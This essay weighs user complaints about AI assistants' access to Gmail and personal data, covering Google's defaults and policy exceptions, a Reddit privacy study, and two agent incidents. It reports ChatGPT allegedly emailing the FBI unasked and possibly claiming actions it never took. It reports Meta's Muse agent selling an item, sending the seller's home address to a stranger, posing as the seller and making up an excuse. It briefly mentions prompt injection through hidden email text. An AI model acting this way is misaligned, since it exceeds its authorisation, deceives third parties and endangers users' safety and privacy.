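| Google had just switched the settings on | It changed nobody's settings | No sign of a mass change, though some people had trouble switching the features off |
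| People had never chosen this access | The features are years old | Largely fair in the United States, where the settings start on |

Google's reply about the settings doesn't address the last complaint. If a setting was on when someone opened their account, Google could leave it on without the user ever having to agree to it. The age of the features is also a weak defense, because someone who left the setting on to keep their inbox tidy wasn't thinking about AI summaries, which Google began turning on by default on phones in 2025.

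The false claim about training made the complaint about defaults easier to dismiss. IBTimes UK's *Google's Gemini AI Enters Gmail* (2026), published in January when Google extended the summaries to all users, quotes a company spokesperson calling the reports "misleading". It then says the difference between personalising a service and training a model "ensures privacy". But a person can object to software summarising their mail without believing anyone trains a model on it.

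### The same complaint a year later

In September 2026 Lauren Weinstein, who runs a long-standing privacy mailing list, was still hearing from people who had found Gemini in their Gmail and insisted they had never turned it on. Weinstein (2026), in *Google's utterly evil Gemini spying on Gmail users*, blames pop-ups several pages long, worded so confusingly that people gave permission while trying to close them. Jackson (2026), in *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail*, says instead that the features are on by default in the United States. The two explanations can't both account for the same person's settings, but they may apply to different users or different features.

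Jackson adds that Google leaves the features off by default in Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland, and says, "That is a choice." This is a good argument because it shows that Gmail can work without them.

Jackson also writes that some users have seen the features turn back on after an update. Jackson notes that certain changes made on a computer don't reach the phone app, which may explain some of these cases. A person could switch the features off on a computer, find them still running on their phone and conclude that Google had turned them back on.

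By November, the complaints were also about what users lose by refusing. Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, found no single switch for Gemini in Gmail and warned that people who disable it lose other features too. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, had complained in June that anyone who wants Gemini in Docs and Sheets must also accept it in Gmail. Google's help page correctly describes the smart feature settings as independent of each other, but each setting controls a bundle of features, so someone who dislikes one feature has to give up the rest of the bundle.

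### Promises that acquired exceptions

In October 2023 Laurie Richardson, a Google vice-president, promised that content from Gmail, Docs or Drive accounts connected to Bard, as Gemini was then called, would be "not seen by human reviewers" and that Google would not use it for training or advertising. The promise is still online, but Google added a note beneath it on 16 October 2026, as the German blog post *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* ("the addendum in brackets", 2026) points out. According to the note, Google may now use data from connected apps to help train generative models, and people may review it "in limited circumstances". Jones's claim about training was wrong about Gmail's own features, but it is partly right about mail that someone connects to the Gemini app.

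The German blogger objects that Google left a clear promise in place and contradicted it in brackets underneath, but doesn't accuse the company of hiding anything, since its help pages explain it all. The blogger also sees a contradiction in Google's advice not to connect apps that contain confidential information. An assistant with access to someone's mailbox is most useful for bills, doctors' letters, contracts and job applications, which are the things people keep confidential. This is the best-reasoned of the complaints, and it applies even when nothing goes wrong.

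A much weaker complaint, which reached the front page of the forum Hacker News on 10 November, prompted the post. An anonymous GitHub user, thisisme6598, alleged in *gemini_files* that Gemini searches a connected mailbox in response to casual questions that don't mention Gmail, and that it may bring in nothing, a summary or an entire file. The complaint was a single text file with no screenshots, logs or count of attempts. In its example, Gemini answered a question about an internet bill with the amount and date of a payment, which many people who had connected their mail would consider a good answer.

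The German blogger treated these tests as a report, not as fact. On the same day, O'Shei (2026), in *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review*, called the text file "a technical reproduction repository" and stated that retrieval is "autonomous and probabilistic". O'Shei also said that automated filters routinely miss booking codes and account numbers. This retelling made the complaint sound more certain but added no evidence. The complaint's central point still holds, because Google confirms that reviewers see some of this material.

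Google also changed its position on advertising in October. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, compares the old and new wording of its privacy policy. Until 16 October, Google promised not to base personalised ads on content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. The new version makes an exception for people who choose to share that content with "other Google services that support personalized ads". Ghedin takes this to include both Gemini and AI Mode in Google Search. Google states that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, so Ghedin's warning seems stronger for AI Mode. Google says human reviewers also see some of the connected data in AI Mode. Both October changes resemble what Koops calls function creep, because each looked like a small addition to an existing text and was easy to miss.

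### The alleged email to the FBI

On 20 September 2026, X user Katie Miller shared Reddit screenshots in which someone who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT was "freaking out" because it had supposedly emailed the FBI without being told to. In the screenshots, ChatGPT appears to admit searching the account and sending the message. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026), Miller's post had more than 8.2 million views within two days, but no independent evidence confirmed that the email existed. A search found no reply from OpenAI.

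The screenshots may be fake, or ChatGPT may have claimed to send an email that it never sent, since chatbots sometimes report actions they haven't taken. It may also have sent one. Michael and Roesner had seen ChatGPT's agent mode act in Gmail earlier in the year without the approval that ordinary chat required, and OpenAI now lets some users turn approval off. But a user with ordinary settings should have seen a request for approval first.

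The Reddit user could have settled much of this by checking Gmail's Sent folder instead of relying on ChatGPT's output. Even a message to the FBI there wouldn't show whether the user had asked for it or had tapped "approve" without reading.

Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) includes the reaction "AI went too far" in its headline, which is an understatement if the story is true. ChatGPT reportedly vowed that there would be "no more" such actions, but that gives people alarmed by the story little reason to feel reassured, because a promise in a chat doesn't change the chatbot's permissions the way disconnecting Gmail does.

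### Muse and the seller's address

The evidence is better for an incident the Guardian reported on 28 September 2026. It involved Muse, an AI agent that Meta had released in the United States six days earlier and advertised as a personal assistant. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) describes the Guardian's report in detail.

Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Muse arranged a sale to a buyer named Usman without Robb knowing that he existed. When Usman asked whether the keyboard was available, Muse immediately replied "Yep still available!" It agreed on a price with him and sent him Robb's home address. Usman arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter and texted that he was there. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out, and Usman gave up after 20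 minutes. An hour later, Muse sent him an apology that said it had "got tied up".

Usman told the Guardian that he had believed throughout that he was talking to Robb. His account makes the incident much more credible than the FBI story, which rests on one person's screenshots. Muse later wrote, "I never asked for consent," but this adds little, for the same reason that ChatGPT's supposed confession adds little.

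It is less clear what Robb had authorised. He said he had entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to give it to buyers, and that Muse accepted low offers without asking him. Writing while Meta was still investigating, Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, could not say whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorisation it already had. Jumali (2026), in *Muse AI Meta Bagikan Alamat Rumah Pengguna, Ini yang Terjadi*, attributes the incident to a misinterpreted permission setting.

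That explanation is compatible with Robb's. A pickup address is meant to tell a buyer where to go, so software could easily treat the entry as permission to share it. But sellers normally decide which buyer gets the address, and they share it only after setting a time when they will be at home. In Nissenbaum's terms, Robb might well have accepted the recipient, but the condition for sharing had not been met.

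Narrower access might not have prevented this, because an agent can hardly sell a keyboard for collection without the listing, the buyer's messages and, at some point, the address. A request for approval just before the agent sent the address would have prevented it. Zhang and colleagues' participants preferred occasional requests of this kind to constant prompts.

Robb's response, quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'*, was about what Muse did. So was much of the online criticism, which Kanchwala (2026) describes in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address* as concern about AI systems making independent decisions. In Fortune's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, Sataua (2026) instead asks how much access agents should have. The online critics' concern seems to fit the incident better, since Robb had willingly given Muse the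 address.

Two weeks earlier, before the general release, the complaint had been about access. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) reports that in early testing Muse inferred a family's location from an Amazon shipping address, and a user's detailed interests from connected accounts. The article calls the bargain "heavily unbalanced". Muse had only drawn conclusions, but that was enough to make it look like a data aggregator.

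### Two and a half million Reddit posts

Stories like these get attention because they are unusual. For a wider sample of complaints, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, collected about 2.5 million submissions and comments posted between December 2022 and July 2024 on r/ChatGPT, Reddit's largest forum about chatbots. The researchers labelled 1,200 by hand and used them to train a program to identify posts about security or privacy. It found 30,240, or 1.2 percent of the total, from 18,851 people.

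Of these posts, 43.7 percent were about what data companies collect and why, 28.9 percent about security and 22.5 percent about how companies use the data. Smaller shares dealt with transparency and control, privacy law, and how long companies keep data. (One post could count towards several of these.)

Ali and colleagues then compared the daily number of posts on each concern in the seven weeks before and after 38 events. Posts about personal data and platform security increased around March 2023, when a bug showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. When OpenAI opened its models to outside developers, more people posted about confidential business data and about the security of apps built on those models. The launch of ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, led people to ask whether paying would keep their data out of training.

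The pattern is believable, but the evidence isn't strong enough to attribute each rise to a particular event. With 38 events in about 20 months, an average 14-week window contains around six of them. The bug, the opening to developers and Italy's ban on ChatGPT all came in March 2023. The researchers partly addressed this by reading posts from around each event. They also didn't adjust post counts for the forum's total activity, so a launch that increased discussion overall could have produced more posts about privacy without making anyone more worried.

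The 1.2 percent figure doesn't measure how many users care about privacy. People go to r/ChatGPT to swap prompts and jokes, and those who worry enough about privacy may never join. The 18,851 authors were about a quarter of one percent of the forum's 7.4 million members, and nobody knows what the others thought.

The study is better evidence of how people argue. As in the Gmail dispute, some complaints were sound and others were mistaken. Users were right that ChatGPT's setting for training on chats was on by default. One user reported, as some Gmail users had, that an update switched data sharing back on after they had opted out. Others believed that ChatGPT was secretly reading their GPS location, or that OpenAI withheld features from people who declined training. Ali and colleagues found no support for either belief, though the second had some basis in experience, because OpenAI had once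 required people to allow training if they wanted to keep their chat history.

### How people object to being asked

Most of these complaints are about what happened after access began, or about access that people don't remember granting. Objections to the request itself are harder to find, and they tend to be about how users are asked. Ghedin writes that because Google "nags its users to try AI stuff", people can easily share something without noticing. Weinstein's complaint about the pop-ups is similar. In both cases, repeated prompts undermine consent, because someone who taps a button to get rid of a message hasn't decided to grant access.

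Other people object when they have to grant access to get something else. One Reddit user who had just paid for ChatGPT Plus couldn't believe that they also had to keep chat history on to run data analysis. They thought this ruled out using it with sensitive data.

Text hidden in a message can misdirect an assistant that has access to a mailbox. That kind of risk seems to be behind the one plain statement of wariness about a request for access. After a security company found a since-fixed flaw in ChatGPT that had exposed data from linked Gmail accounts, the Danish blogger Allan (2026) wrote in *Sikkerhedshul i ChatGPT* that he uses Claude a little in daily life and would of course double-check if it asked for access to an external system.

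Allan is predicting what he would do, and he is worried about a security hole, not Anthropic's motives. Ghedin and Weinstein do question motives, but they give no sign of having thought well of Google's assistant beforehand. None of these writers describes liking a chatbot and then thinking less of it because it asked for access to their email. The closest example is a Reddit user who wrote, "The data gathering is scary, it know[s] my name and my university," but that user's opinion changed because of what the chatbot seemed to know, without any request for access.

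### People who wanted the access

Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini can now access your Gmail and Docs* argues that a connected assistant can save a lot of time by summarising messages, checking a calendar and finding flight details, and may be the closest thing yet to one that "just knows" what its user needs. Singh connected several Gmail accounts to ChatGPT and let it write first drafts of replies, and evidently found the access worthwhile. Ellis's warning implies that some people would miss the features if they turned them off.

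Ali and colleagues call one group of Reddit users "privacy-dismissive". Some thought phones and websites already tracked them so closely that a chatbot made no difference. One wrote, "I'd give them all my data to improve the bot if I could!" The comment was about data in general, and its author might have hesitated to share an email account, which also contains other people's messages.

The researchers separate these users from a "resigned" group, who also hand over their data but don't think they are getting a good deal. "At some point, I gave up," one user in this group wrote. A company can't distinguish between the two groups by counting connected accounts.

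A few people were annoyed that they weren't given a choice. Ali and colleagues quote one EU citizen who hated having no way to opt in to ChatGPT features that privacy law had delayed in Europe. Like the Americans who complained about Gmail's defaults, this user wanted to make the decision themselves.
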